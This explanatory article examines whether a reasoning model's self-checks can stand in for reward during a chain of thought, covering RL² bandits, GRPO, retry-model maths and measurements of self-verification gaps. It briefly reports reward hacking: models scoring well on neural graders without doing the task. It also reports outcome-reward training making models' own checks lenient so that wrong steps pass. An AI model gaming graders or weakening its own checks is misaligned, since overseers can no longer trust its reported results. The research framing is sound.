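# Self-verification in place of reward within a chain of thought

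## What does reward do in meta-reinforcement learning, and what does a chain of thought lack?

In self-verification, a language model checks its own answer, or a step toward it, without outside feedback. This matters most for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. While working on a problem, such a model may try an approach, recompute a line, decide that the line was wrong and start again. If the model is scored at all, the score comes only after the trace (the whole chain of thought for one problem) has ended in an answer.

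Reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, includes agents that get better at a new task while they are working on it. These agents see rewards as they work, but a reasoning model sees none during its chain of thought, so it has to rely on its own checks to guide its reasoning. Whether those checks can replace rewards depends on what the rewards do for the agents.

### Reward, value and the two loops

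In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. Its policy maps the current state to probabilities over actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) illustrates this with a racing game. The state is the view of the track plus information such as the car's speed, the actions are steering, accelerating and braking, and the reward can be as simple as 1 at the finish and 0 before it.

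A racer halfway round has received nothing yet, though it may be doing well or badly. Value is the quantity that captures the difference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the value of a state as the expected return from there on, where the return Gₜ is the sum of the rewards still to come, often with a discount on later ones:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

If the only reward is a 0 or a 1 at the end of a trace, and nothing is discounted, this expectation is the probability that continuing from the current point ends in success, and that probability is the trace's value at that point. Unlike reward, which comes from outside the agent, value is an estimate that has to be learned.

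Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on a distribution of tasks, rather than a single task, so that it learns each new one quickly. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot chef that practises in many kitchens and then needs only a little time to find the pots in a new one. Meta-RL involves two nested learning processes. The outer loop works across many tasks and changes the network's weights. The inner loop works within one task, and in the design that matters for chains of thought, it changes only what the network holds in memory. The inner loop can therefore keep learning with the weights frozen, as *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out.

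Tasks can differ in what they reward, and the agent starts each one without knowing which task it has. Beck and colleagues therefore include the latest reward in the agent's observations, along with the state and the previous action. They note that observations in other problems with hidden information don't usually include reward. In meta-RL, reward therefore guides the outer loop's weight updates and also provides evidence about the current task in the inner loop.

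### RL² and its bandits

The standard example of meta-reinforcement learning is *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), which uses a recurrent neural network, a network that passes a hidden state (a vector of numbers) from each time step to the next. Training consists of trials. At the start of each trial, the environment draws a task, and the agent plays n episodes of it. Each episode begins from a fresh starting state, but the task's rules stay the same throughout the trial.

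After each action a, the environment returns the next state s, a reward r and a termination flag d, which is 1 if the episode has just ended. The network receives the tuple (s, a, r, d) as its next input. Its hidden state is kept between episodes, so it can use what it learned in the first episode during the second, but the hidden state is reset when the trial ends. The outer loop, an off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusts the weights to increase the total discounted reward over the whole trial. Under this objective, a poor first episode can be worthwhile if it yields information that later episodes use.

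Duan and colleagues tested this on multi-armed bandits, the simplest problems in which an agent has to explore. A bandit is like a row of slot machines, where arm i pays 1 with a fixed probability pᵢ and otherwise pays nothing. For each bandit, they drew every pᵢ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and let the agent make a set number of pulls. They compared RL² with random play and several hand-designed methods, including the Gittins index, which scores each arm separately and is optimal for endless play with discounting. The figures are total rewards, averaged over 1,000 bandits. The last column is calculated from the average value of the best of k uniform draws, which is k/(k+1).

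| Arms | Pulls | Random play | Gittins index | RL² | Best arm known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 | 416.7 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 | 490.2 |

With five arms and ten pulls, the trained network matches methods that people designed for this problem, but it falls behind them with 50 arms and 500 pulls. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it performed as well as that strategy, so the shortfall came from the outer loop's training and not from what the network could represent.

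Without r in the input tuple, the agent's history carries no information about p₁ to p₅. A bandit has no state, so Duan and colleagues fed in a constant placeholder. The termination flag doesn't depend on which arms are good, and the agent chooses the actions itself. After any number of pulls, the expected reward of every arm is still one half, as it was at the start, so every policy averages 5.0 over ten pulls, the same as random play. More training would not help, even though the outer loop still has access to every reward. The outer loop could build in a preference for arm 3 if arm 3 tended to be good across tasks, but here all the arms come from the same distribution. The entire gain from 5.0 to 6.7, about half of what knowing the best arm in advance would bring, therefore depends on the reward input.

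Bandits are an extreme case, though. The same researchers also had an agent search small mazes for a target that stayed in the same place for the whole trial, and the average successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. Because this agent received images, it could in principle have remembered where it saw the target without using the reward r.

### Training on the final answer

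Reasoning models do get rewards in the outer loop. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek-AI describes the procedure for R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning. The model writes 16 outputs for each question. A rule-based grader compares each final answer with the known one or, for coding tasks, runs the program against test cases. Outputs earn a further reward for putting their reasoning inside the designated tags, but the content of the reasoning is neither rewarded nor penalized. DeepSeek-AI chose not to use a neural network as the grader for these tasks because, in its experience, models trained at large scale learn to score well with such a grader without doing the task well.

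The weights then change by a policy gradient, whose core is one line in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights and π for the policy. The gradient term gives the direction to move the weights to make action a more likely in state s, and Ψ measures how good the action turned out to be. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely in future and a negative Ψ makes it less likely, and the procedure works without an explanation of why the action was good.

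The raw reward makes a poor Ψ. On an easy question nearly every output earns a 1, and reinforcing all of them says little about which were better. What helps is the advantage, meaning how much better an output did than was to be expected. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second large network (the critic) to supply the expectation as an estimate of value. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek-AI used, drops the critic and compares each output with the others written for the same question:

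Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are right, and count only the reward for correctness. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to learning. (The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model.)

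Every token, or word piece, in an output gets the same Aᵢ. In R1-Zero's training, an output could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to twice that. A trace that goes wrong early and catches the mistake a page later scores the same as one that never went wrong. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when two traces both succeed or both fail, outcome reward does not distinguish one that was on track from one that was not.

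Although the signal is crude, training with it raised R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers have since revised GRPO, for example by changing the normalisation or the limits on updates, but *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that these variants still rely mainly on the reward for the final outcome. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) finds that the prominent published recipes do too, and that they leave out existing methods for scoring individual reasoning steps. Laboratories' unpublished training runs may differ.

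Because GRPO drops the critic, no part of the algorithm estimates the value of an unfinished reasoning trace. If a reasoning model trained with GRPO has such an estimate, it did not learn it by training against an explicit one.

### A trace as a trial

In January 2025 two groups proposed that a reasoning model working on a problem is in the same position as the RL² agent. Setlur, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LLM test-time compute involves solving a meta-RL problem*, treat each problem as a separate task. The state starts as the text of the problem, and each action adds a token to it. All problems share these rules but differ in the reward function, which gives 1 to outputs that contain the right answer to that problem. The model does not know this function when it meets a new problem. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, use much the same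 setup, but they doubt that ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to produce the adaptive behaviour they want.

Both cut the trace into episodes. An episode might be one complete attempt at the problem, or a stretch of checking between two attempts. When Qu and colleagues analysed traces from a DeepSeek model, they made their cuts at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", where the text breaks off its line of thought. Most of RL² then finds a partner:

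| RL² | Reasoning model |
|---|---|
| Task drawn from a distribution | One problem from the training set |
| Trial of n episodes | The whole trace, with its answer |
| Episode | One attempt, or one unbroken line of thought |
| State s | The problem and everything written so far |
| Action a | The next token |
| Termination flag d | A break that the model writes itself |
| Hidden state kept across episodes | The context, with the activations computed from it |
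| Outer loop on the trial's total reward | Outer loop on the final answer's reward |
| Reward r after every action | Nothing |

The comparison between hidden state and context is sound. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a protocol for language models that is almost the same as RL²'s, in which the model repeats one task over several episodes and keeps the full transcript of earlier episodes in context.

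The outer loops match less well. Xiang and colleagues give two possible objectives for K attempts at a problem. The first, based on RL², adds up the rewards of all K attempts. The second, from a later variant called E-RL², counts only the last attempt's reward, which leaves the earlier attempts free for exploration. Outcome-reward training resembles E-RL², since a wrong attempt in the middle of a trace doesn't lower the reward if the final answer is right. Setlur and colleagues expected a sparse reward at the end of a long trace to be hard to learn from, and some training objectives now add a reward for progress within the trace.

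The last row of the table is about what the model gets to see, which is separate from the dispute over what the outer loop should count. In the formulas of Xiang and colleagues, each attempt depends on the question and the earlier attempts, but not on the rewards of those attempts. In RL², rewards were part of every input. Setlur and colleagues say that what a model learns about a problem as it writes "can be thought of as collecting rewards" on practice episodes. That fairly describes the role they want the information to play, but the model collects no rewards. Even after the grader scores the finished trace, the score goes to the training algorithm and never enters the model's context.

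Experiments that put rewards into the context suggest that a language model loses something when its chain of thought has none. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) reports that models improved when they saw their own earlier predictions with the rewards for them. When the rewards were removed or inverted, the gain over having no examples was negligible, much as expected from the bandit arithmetic. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, showed models a numerical score after each response and saw the later responses improve. The interpretation is disputed. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), which gave models their earlier attempts at a task along with the scores, concludes that the process is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning.

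The evidence from a coding system that Xiang and colleagues discuss is more mixed. Its model sees the results of public tests and revises its program over several turns. When the experimenters replaced those results with output from an unrelated problem, further revisions still helped, though less than with the true results. Some of the improvement evidently did not depend on accurate feedback.

That would be impossible on the bandits, because the agent's input contains no information about a bandit's payoffs except r. For a reasoning problem, Xiang and colleagues take the reward to be a deterministic function of the prompt, so the text the model has already read determines which answers are correct. In that respect the model is closer to the agent in the maze, which has the target somewhere in view. But the model has to work out whether an answer is correct, using however many tokens that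 takes, while the RL² agent was given a reward after every action.

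## How can a model's own check do the work of a reward?

Countdown is a number puzzle in which checking an answer takes one line, so it shows the mechanism in its simplest form. The game has run on British television since 1982 (Alliot, 2015, *The (Final) Countdown*) and is now a common test for language models. The player gets a few numbers and a target. Under the rules given to the model in *LLM-First Search* (2025), each move combines two numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or whole-number division and replaces them with the result. The player wins if the last number left equals the target. Four starting numbers give 1,152 possible paths, according to *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), and the same way of counting gives 48 for three.

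Take the numbers 3, 7 and 8 and the target 29. A short trace might run like this:

| Attempt | Result | Comparison with 29 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 7 + 8 | 18 | 11 too low | Reject |
| 3 × 8 + 7 | 31 | 2 too high | Reject |
| 3 × 7 + 8 | 29 | Equal | Accept and stop |

Without the third column, the trace would be three sums with no reason to stop at the last one. Each comparison does what the reward r did for the RL² agent. It comes after an attempt, stays in the context and affects what the model tries next. The first comparison suggests that addition alone won't reach the target. The second is more specific, because 31 is 2 too high and swapping the 7 and the 8 lowers the total by exactly 2. An outcome reward would have been 0 for both 18 and 31, so here the check is more informative than the reward it replaces.

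Some training data explicitly includes the comparison. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) reproduces a program-generated search in which the line "31,25 unequal: No Solution" appears when the total is 31 and the target is 25.

The check also has to test the whole condition. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a game in which the numbers 2, 3 and 5 must all be used to reach 10. The first move, 2 × 5, gives 10 but leaves the 3 unused, and adding or subtracting it gives 13 or 7. A check that only compared the latest result with the target would wrongly accept 2 × 5. The solution is 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10.

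### The retry model

Most checks are less reliable than comparing two integers. To see how much a fallible check helps, suppose that each attempt is right with probability s, and that the check accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, the false acceptance rate. Suppose also that the model keeps trying until the check accepts an answer, and that each attempt and check is independent of the others.

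A single attempt is right and accepted with probability st, and wrong and accepted with probability (1−s)f. Otherwise the model is back where it started. The final accuracy A therefore satisfies

A = st + [1 − st − (1−s)f] · A

and solving for A gives

A = st / (st + (1−s)f)

By Bayes' rule, when the model's check accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by t/f, where t is the probability that the check accepts a right answer and f is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If s is the probability that the answer is right before the check and A is the probability after acceptance, then A/(1−A) = s/(1−s) × t/f.

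Suppose a model's answers are right with probability s = 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4. If its check accepts right answers with probability t = 0.9 and wrong ones with probability f = 0.1, acceptance multiplies those odds by t/f = 9, and the accuracy of accepted answers is 0.69. Cutting f to 0.02 raises the factor to 45 and the accuracy to 0.92. If t = f, the check accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so accuracy stays at 0.2 however long the model goes on.

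More retries can't raise accuracy above the limit A, which is the check's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right). *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) subtracts the solver's unaided accuracy from that precision and calls the difference "verifier gain". In the first example, the gain is 0.49.

Real traces end, so the number of attempts matters too. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a budget of N attempts. Write q = st + (1−s)f for the chance that any one attempt gets accepted, and count it as a failure if the check accepts none:

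A(N) = (st/q) · [1 − (1−q)^N]

The table applies this to five attempts, again with s = 0.2.

| t | f | Accuracy, five attempts | Accuracy, unlimited attempts | Average attempts until acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

With five attempts, cutting f from 0.1 to 0.02 adds 7 percentage points, compared with 23 when attempts are unlimited. Even the perfect check in the last row fails whenever all five attempts are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8⁵, or about a third. The fourth row shows that a check that rejects most right answers works quite well if the model can retry forever but is nearly useless if it has to finish soon.

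### When mistakes repeat

This calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose 0.2 is an average over many problems, and the model always solves a fifth of them and never solves the rest. Then retrying leaves accuracy at 0.2 whatever t and f are, because no problem has both right and wrong attempts for the check to choose between.

Real problems fall between these extremes. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems from the MATH competition set 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

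Checks also repeat their mistakes. If two checks erred independently, passing the second would multiply the odds by t/f again and raise the 0.69 above to 0.95. But in Iyengar's data from MATH-500, another set of competition problems, about a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote of such judges can even lower precision, if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar found this on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

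Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that the problems that take many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a wrong answer is more likely to pass the check. When they assigned a penalty to accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation.

These experiments used separate samples and, in Iyengar's case, separate judges. Within one trace, the model reads its earlier attempts before it writes the next, and it uses the same weights to solve and to check. Reading earlier attempts can help, as the 31 helped to find 29. But a model that has misread the problem will probably check its answer against the same misreading.

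### Tiny transformers that check every step

A chain of thought usually has several steps, and a model can check each one as it goes. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) analyses a setup in which the model proposes a step and then labels it correct or incorrect. If the label is "incorrect", the model discards the step and tries again from the same state.

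Their main theorem is that, with unlimited computation, this kind of checking does at least as well as not checking if and only if the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate add up to no more than 1. In the notation above, this is (1−t) + f ≤ 1, or t ≥ f. So even a weak check helps if it beats guessing. For a problem of n steps, the accuracy is the retry formula raised to the power n, so small gains at each step compound. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.8 finishes ten steps correctly 11% of the time. Checking every step with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 raises that to 76%.

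The theorem assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier rejections. Yu and colleagues also consider the more realistic case in which a rejected attempt is a sign that the model doesn't understand the current state, so further errors become more likely. The sufficient condition they prove for this case is much stricter. If s is still 0.8 and t is still 0.9, and the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted falls by up to a fifth after each rejection, their bound guarantees an improvement only for f below 0.375, while the simple theorem allows any f up to 0.9.

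The experiments tested the idea on transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, that multiplied integers and filled in Sudoku grids. The models first imitated worked solutions, then learned to predict the labels that a rule-based checker had assigned to their own steps. Some learned a single label per step (binary) and others a label for each element of the step (detailed). The table gives per cent accuracy on the harder problems of the kind seen in training, which have factors of six to eight digits or grids with 36 to 53 blanks. "Trace-back" means the model may also return to earlier steps after repeated rejections.

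| Task, size and labels | Never trained to check | Trained to check, checking off | Checking on | Checking with trace-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 1M, binary | 2.0 | 52.7 | 44.6 | 35.5 |
| Multiplication, 4M, binary | 37.3 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| Multiplication, 16M, binary | 65.9 | 65.2 | 76.7 | 74.9 |
| Sudoku, 4M, detailed | 3.3 | 5.2 | 16.9 | 45.7 |
| Sudoku, 16M, detailed | 48.8 | 46.9 | 57.9 | 70.7 |

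Part of the benefit came from learning to check, even when the model did no checking at test time. For the smallest multiplication model, all of the benefit came from this, and turning the checks on lowered its accuracy by 8 points. Its false rejection rate was 38% and its false acceptance rate 4%. Accuracy fell even though these rates add up to far less than 1, which satisfies the theorem's condition. The test allowed 64 steps, not infinitely many, and a model that wrongly rejects a step may well reject it again. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the high false rejection rate.

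They then trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. The 4M multiplication model with binary labels improved from 62.2% to 77.0%, but its checks became less strict. False rejections fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, while false acceptances rose from 2.4% to 55.5%, so t/f in the retry model dropped from about 32 to under 2. The model had become better at proposing steps (90% of them were right, up from 78%), and it now accepted most of them. Across their experiments, false acceptances rose in 20 of the 25 cases where false rejections fell by more than five points.

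One explanation, given by Yu and colleagues, is that false rejections use up steps, so a lenient check can earn more reward than a strict one when steps are limited. Leniency is also easy to learn, since a small change near the model's output is enough.

Reinforcement learning also made checking more frequent in a variant where the model could skip it, but only under some conditions. The 4M multiplication model came to check often if training sampled its attempts with more randomness, and rarely otherwise. In a controlled run, Yu and colleagues replaced the model's verdicts with ones that had fixed error rates. With 10% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, the share of steps that the model checked rose to 59.8%. With 40% false rejections, it fell to zero. Frequent checking therefore suggests that checking is worthwhile under the training budget, but the model's verdicts may still have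 become worse at telling correct steps from incorrect ones.

Each of these results comes from a single training run and has no error bars. Yu and colleagues leave open how far the results apply to models that reason in natural language.

### New information and computation

The verdict serves here as a substitute for reward, but unlike a bandit's payout, it gives the model no new information. When a model computes 3 × 7 + 8 and compares the result with 29, the puzzle already implied the outcome.

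Setlur and colleagues argue that a model can gain information without outside feedback because each episode can sharpen its belief about the reward function. They expect the mutual information between that function and the tokens written so far to grow. Read strictly, this can't be right when the problem's text fixes the answer, because the reward function then has no uncertainty left for the tokens to remove. The claim makes sense for a limited reasoner, which has all the information it needs but hasn't yet worked out the answer, and Setlur and colleagues do refer to the model's own approximate belief. They add that checking has to be easier for the model than generating, since all the supervision comes from the model, but how often this is true has to be measured.

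A check can't supply a missing criterion. Suppose the Countdown puzzle left out the target, and only the grader knew it. The model could compute 18, 31 and 29 correctly and have no reason to prefer any of them. A reward after each attempt would provide that reason, as it does in a bandit task. Checking also doesn't help with a date the model never learned, because the second attempt relies on the same faulty memory as the first.

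Often the model can check only part of what makes an answer correct. Stroebl and colleagues let models resample programs until they passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of coding problems, and then ran the accepted programs on a much larger set of hidden tests. Some programs failed because the original tests had missed their errors, and weaker models had a higher rate of these false acceptances than stronger ones. For several models, even unlimited retries against the original tests could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

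The same distinction probably explains why trace-back helped in Sudoku and not in multiplication. The tiny transformers were given only the current state of the problem. A wrong digit in a Sudoku grid can later conflict with another digit. But if a model turns 12 × 34 into 12 × 30 + 50 instead of 12 × 30 + 48, nothing in the new expression shows the mistake. As Yu and colleagues note, finding it would take recalculating all the earlier steps, which their models no longer had.

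A model's own check can replace a reward only where the model can work out from its context and knowledge what counts as success. It can do this for mathematics with a stated goal and puzzles with explicit rules, but not for tasks where success depends on an unknown payoff or an unstated preference.

### Is this only search?

One might object that none of this is reinforcement learning. Computer programs have long solved puzzles like Countdown by generating candidates and testing them against the goal, and nobody calls the test a reward. Language models can learn to write out such a search. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* describes Stream of Search, a format that records a whole search tree, including dead ends, as one sequence of tokens. The program that generates these training examples does not learn while it searches.

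The retry model somewhat supports the objection, because s is the same on the hundredth attempt as on the first. The check filters the model's proposals but never improves them, whereas an agent that learns from reward gets better at choosing.

The best reply is from Qu and colleagues, who regard the token stream as running a reinforcement learning algorithm on the problem, with the earlier episodes as its training data. On this view, as in RL², the model's behaviour improves as its context grows longer. The Countdown trace fits this description. After seeing that 31 is 2 too high, a model has good reason to try swapping the 7 and the 8, and the third attempt is more likely to succeed than the first. But a search program that ranks its moves by distance from the target also uses feedback this way, so the line between reinforcement learning and search is not sharp. The reinforcement learning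 description adds the prediction that the chance of success should rise from one episode to the next because of what the earlier ones revealed.

Qu and colleagues tested for this in a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They cut its traces off after a given number of episodes, made it answer immediately, and took a majority vote over several such answers. On harder questions, more episodes did not bring steady progress. Stopping after far fewer episodes and taking a vote was often more accurate for the same amount of computation. The result is from early 2025 and covers one family of models, but "search" looks like the better word for those traces, and not an especially efficient one. The retry model applies under either name, since it requires only an attempt, a verdict and the option to try again.

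## Are models better at checking answers than at producing them?

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them takes some searching, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Filling in a Sudoku grid may take an hour, while checking a full one only means looking along every row, column and box. A formal proof can take years to find, but a patient reader can then check it line by line. Computer scientists expect that many problems of this kind can't be solved as quickly as their answers can be checked, though nobody has proved it.

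A check can stand in for a reward only if the model accepts its own right answers more often than its own wrong ones, and a problem that is easy to check in principle doesn't guarantee this. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that a problem's complexity should hardly affect how well a language model does if the model is doing something like approximate retrieval. On that view, a model would check well where its training data contained a lot of checking, whether or not checking is easier than producing an answer.

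### Defining the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn the question into a measurement. A model G generates many answers to each problem, and a model V scores them. The scores then serve as weights on G's answers. In the simplest case an accepted answer has weight 1 and a rejected one has weight 0, so the weighting just throws away the rejects. With J for average accuracy, the generation-verification gap is

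gap(G, V) = J(G's answers, reweighted by V) − J(G's answers)

In self-verification, V and G are the same model. Suppose it writes 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right. If it accepts right answers at rate t = 0.9 and wrong ones at rate f = 0.3, it keeps 540 right answers and 120 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 540/660, or 82%, compared with 60% before checking, so the gap is 22 percentage points.

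The reweighting happens within each problem, so this figure assumes that the model has the same 60% chance of solving each problem. If it instead always solves 600 of 1,000 problems and never solves the other 400, the gap is zero, for the same reason that retries gain nothing there. The pooled share of right answers among those accepted would still be 82%, because the filter drops many of the problems the model never solves. This is useful if the model may decline to answer, but it doesn't help the model solve more problems.

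A strong generator leaves little room for a gap, since a check can add at most one point to 99% accuracy. The check in the example would raise accuracy from 99% to about 99.7%, which looks negligible but removes two thirds of the errors. Such a model's remaining errors are also likely to be subtle, as Song and colleagues point out, so f would probably be higher than 0.3. They therefore define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the room left for improvement and averages the results.

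### What the measurements found

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and checked every answer once. The table shows selected results for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For these results, the model checked each answer by writing out its reasoning and then giving a yes or no.

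| Model | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5B | 26.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-2, 1.5B | 48.8 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen-2, 7B | 76.4 | 2.4 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-2, 72B | 81.7 | 2.5 | 20.2 |
| Llama-2, 7B | 11.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama-2, 13B | 21.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama-2, 70B | 48.4 | 4.0 | 13.8 |

These gaps are much smaller than 22 points. On GSM8K, no gap reached 8 points with any model or kind of check the researchers tried. The smallest models gained almost nothing, even though they solved a fair number of problems.

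For some kinds of check, Song and colleagues report that the relative gap rises steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining, and they conjecture that it is linear in the logarithm of that amount. But when the models scored answers from 1 to 10, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 had a larger relative gap (6.9%) than the 7-billion-parameter one (5.5%). Two of the three families of models with assistant training that they tested didn't show the trend.

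The results also depend on how the model is asked for its verdict. One method skips the written reasoning and ranks answers by the probability the model gives to the word "Correct". With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5, keeping the top fifth of answers by this ranking lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. When the same model reasoned first and then answered yes or no, filtering raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Different checks also made different mistakes, and keeping only answers that passed several of them usually helped.

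Although a Sudoku solution is easier to check than to find, only the largest of four Qwen-2 models, with 72 billion parameters, gained from checking its own answers on 4×4 grids. That model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering by its own verdicts added 17 percentage points. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pretraining data includes people checking mathematics but rarely anyone checking a Sudoku. If so, a problem's complexity limits how much easier checking can be than solving, and the model's training determines whether it benefits from that difference.

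When one model checks another's answers, the gap between checking and producing widens as the checker gets stronger and narrows as the generator gets stronger, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot. A model that improves at both therefore makes its own checking task harder.

Trivia questions showed no gap. On Natural Questions, the largest Qwen-2 answered 41% correctly, and using its own verdicts changed that by less than half a point. No model gained a full point. Song and colleagues propose that a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, so asking again adds no information. For this test, though, they report only the one-word check, which was the less reliable kind on mathematics.

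### Facts that a model recognises but cannot recall

People often recognise a name they couldn't have produced, and *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) finds a similar gap between recognising and producing facts in language models. The paper distinguishes this factual gap from the computational gap in problems like Sudoku, and from an aesthetic gap, as when a model prefers prose it couldn't have written.

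To control what the models had seen, the researchers invented 150 facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They fine-tuned eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to produce the answer, to confirm a true statement and to reject a false one. All eight learned to check answers before they learned to produce them. For a period in between, the models judged statements well above chance but could produce almost none of the answers. The gap usually closed with more training.

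Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap between checking and producing, because the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed while their ability to check them faded more slowly. In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on new answers that replaced the old ones. The models then produced only the new answers but accepted both the new and the old, so a check by such a model would pass an outdated answer.

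Larger commercial models show a similar pattern. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, discarding the ones it rejected would raise accuracy among the rest from 50% to 87%.

That condition matters because the experimenters supplied the wrong scores. When GPT 5.4 itself gives a wrong score, it is one to which the model assigns a high probability, so it may be much harder for the model to reject. Davidson and colleagues found a hint of this in tests on the American pop charts. Models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later. They did not test whether filtering a model's own answers helps. The near-zero gap on Natural Questions comes from that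 kind of filtering, so the two studies don't contradict each other, and the Natural Questions result is more relevant to a chain of thought.

More reasoning hardly changed accuracy at producing or checking facts, and it made the GPT models more likely to accept statements, whether right or wrong.

### Why a model misses its own mistakes

Suppose a model has learned that every fourth year is a leap year but not that 1900 was an exception. When asked how many days passed between 1 February and 1 March 1900, it answers 29 instead of 28. If it checks by counting again, it relies on the same misconception, gets 29 again and accepts the wrong answer.

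Even a modest number of such errors makes accepted answers much less reliable. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and accepts 90% of its right answers. If all its errors were slips and it accepted 10% of them, 93% of its accepted answers would be right. If half of its errors instead came from misconceptions and it accepted all of those, it would accept 55% of its wrong answers, and only 71% of its accepted answers would be right.

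A model might also have the knowledge to spot an error but fail to use it on text it has just written. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by planting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The simplest error is 1 + 1 = 3. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in the reply attributed to it, lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

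Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportion of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school-level word problems, it was 97%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%, which is good evidence that the models could already correct many of these errors.

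Tsui traces the effect to training data. In typical assistant training data, the median example contains no "Wait", "But" or similar correction marker, while traces from reasoning models contain dozens. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 5,300 such traces cut its blind spot by 76%. In two small models, Tsui also found a direction in the hidden states that separates the user's text from the model's own. Shifting the activations along this direction made the models correct more of the planted errors. The word "Wait" hardly moves the activations in this direction, so there seems to be more than one way to trigger a correction.

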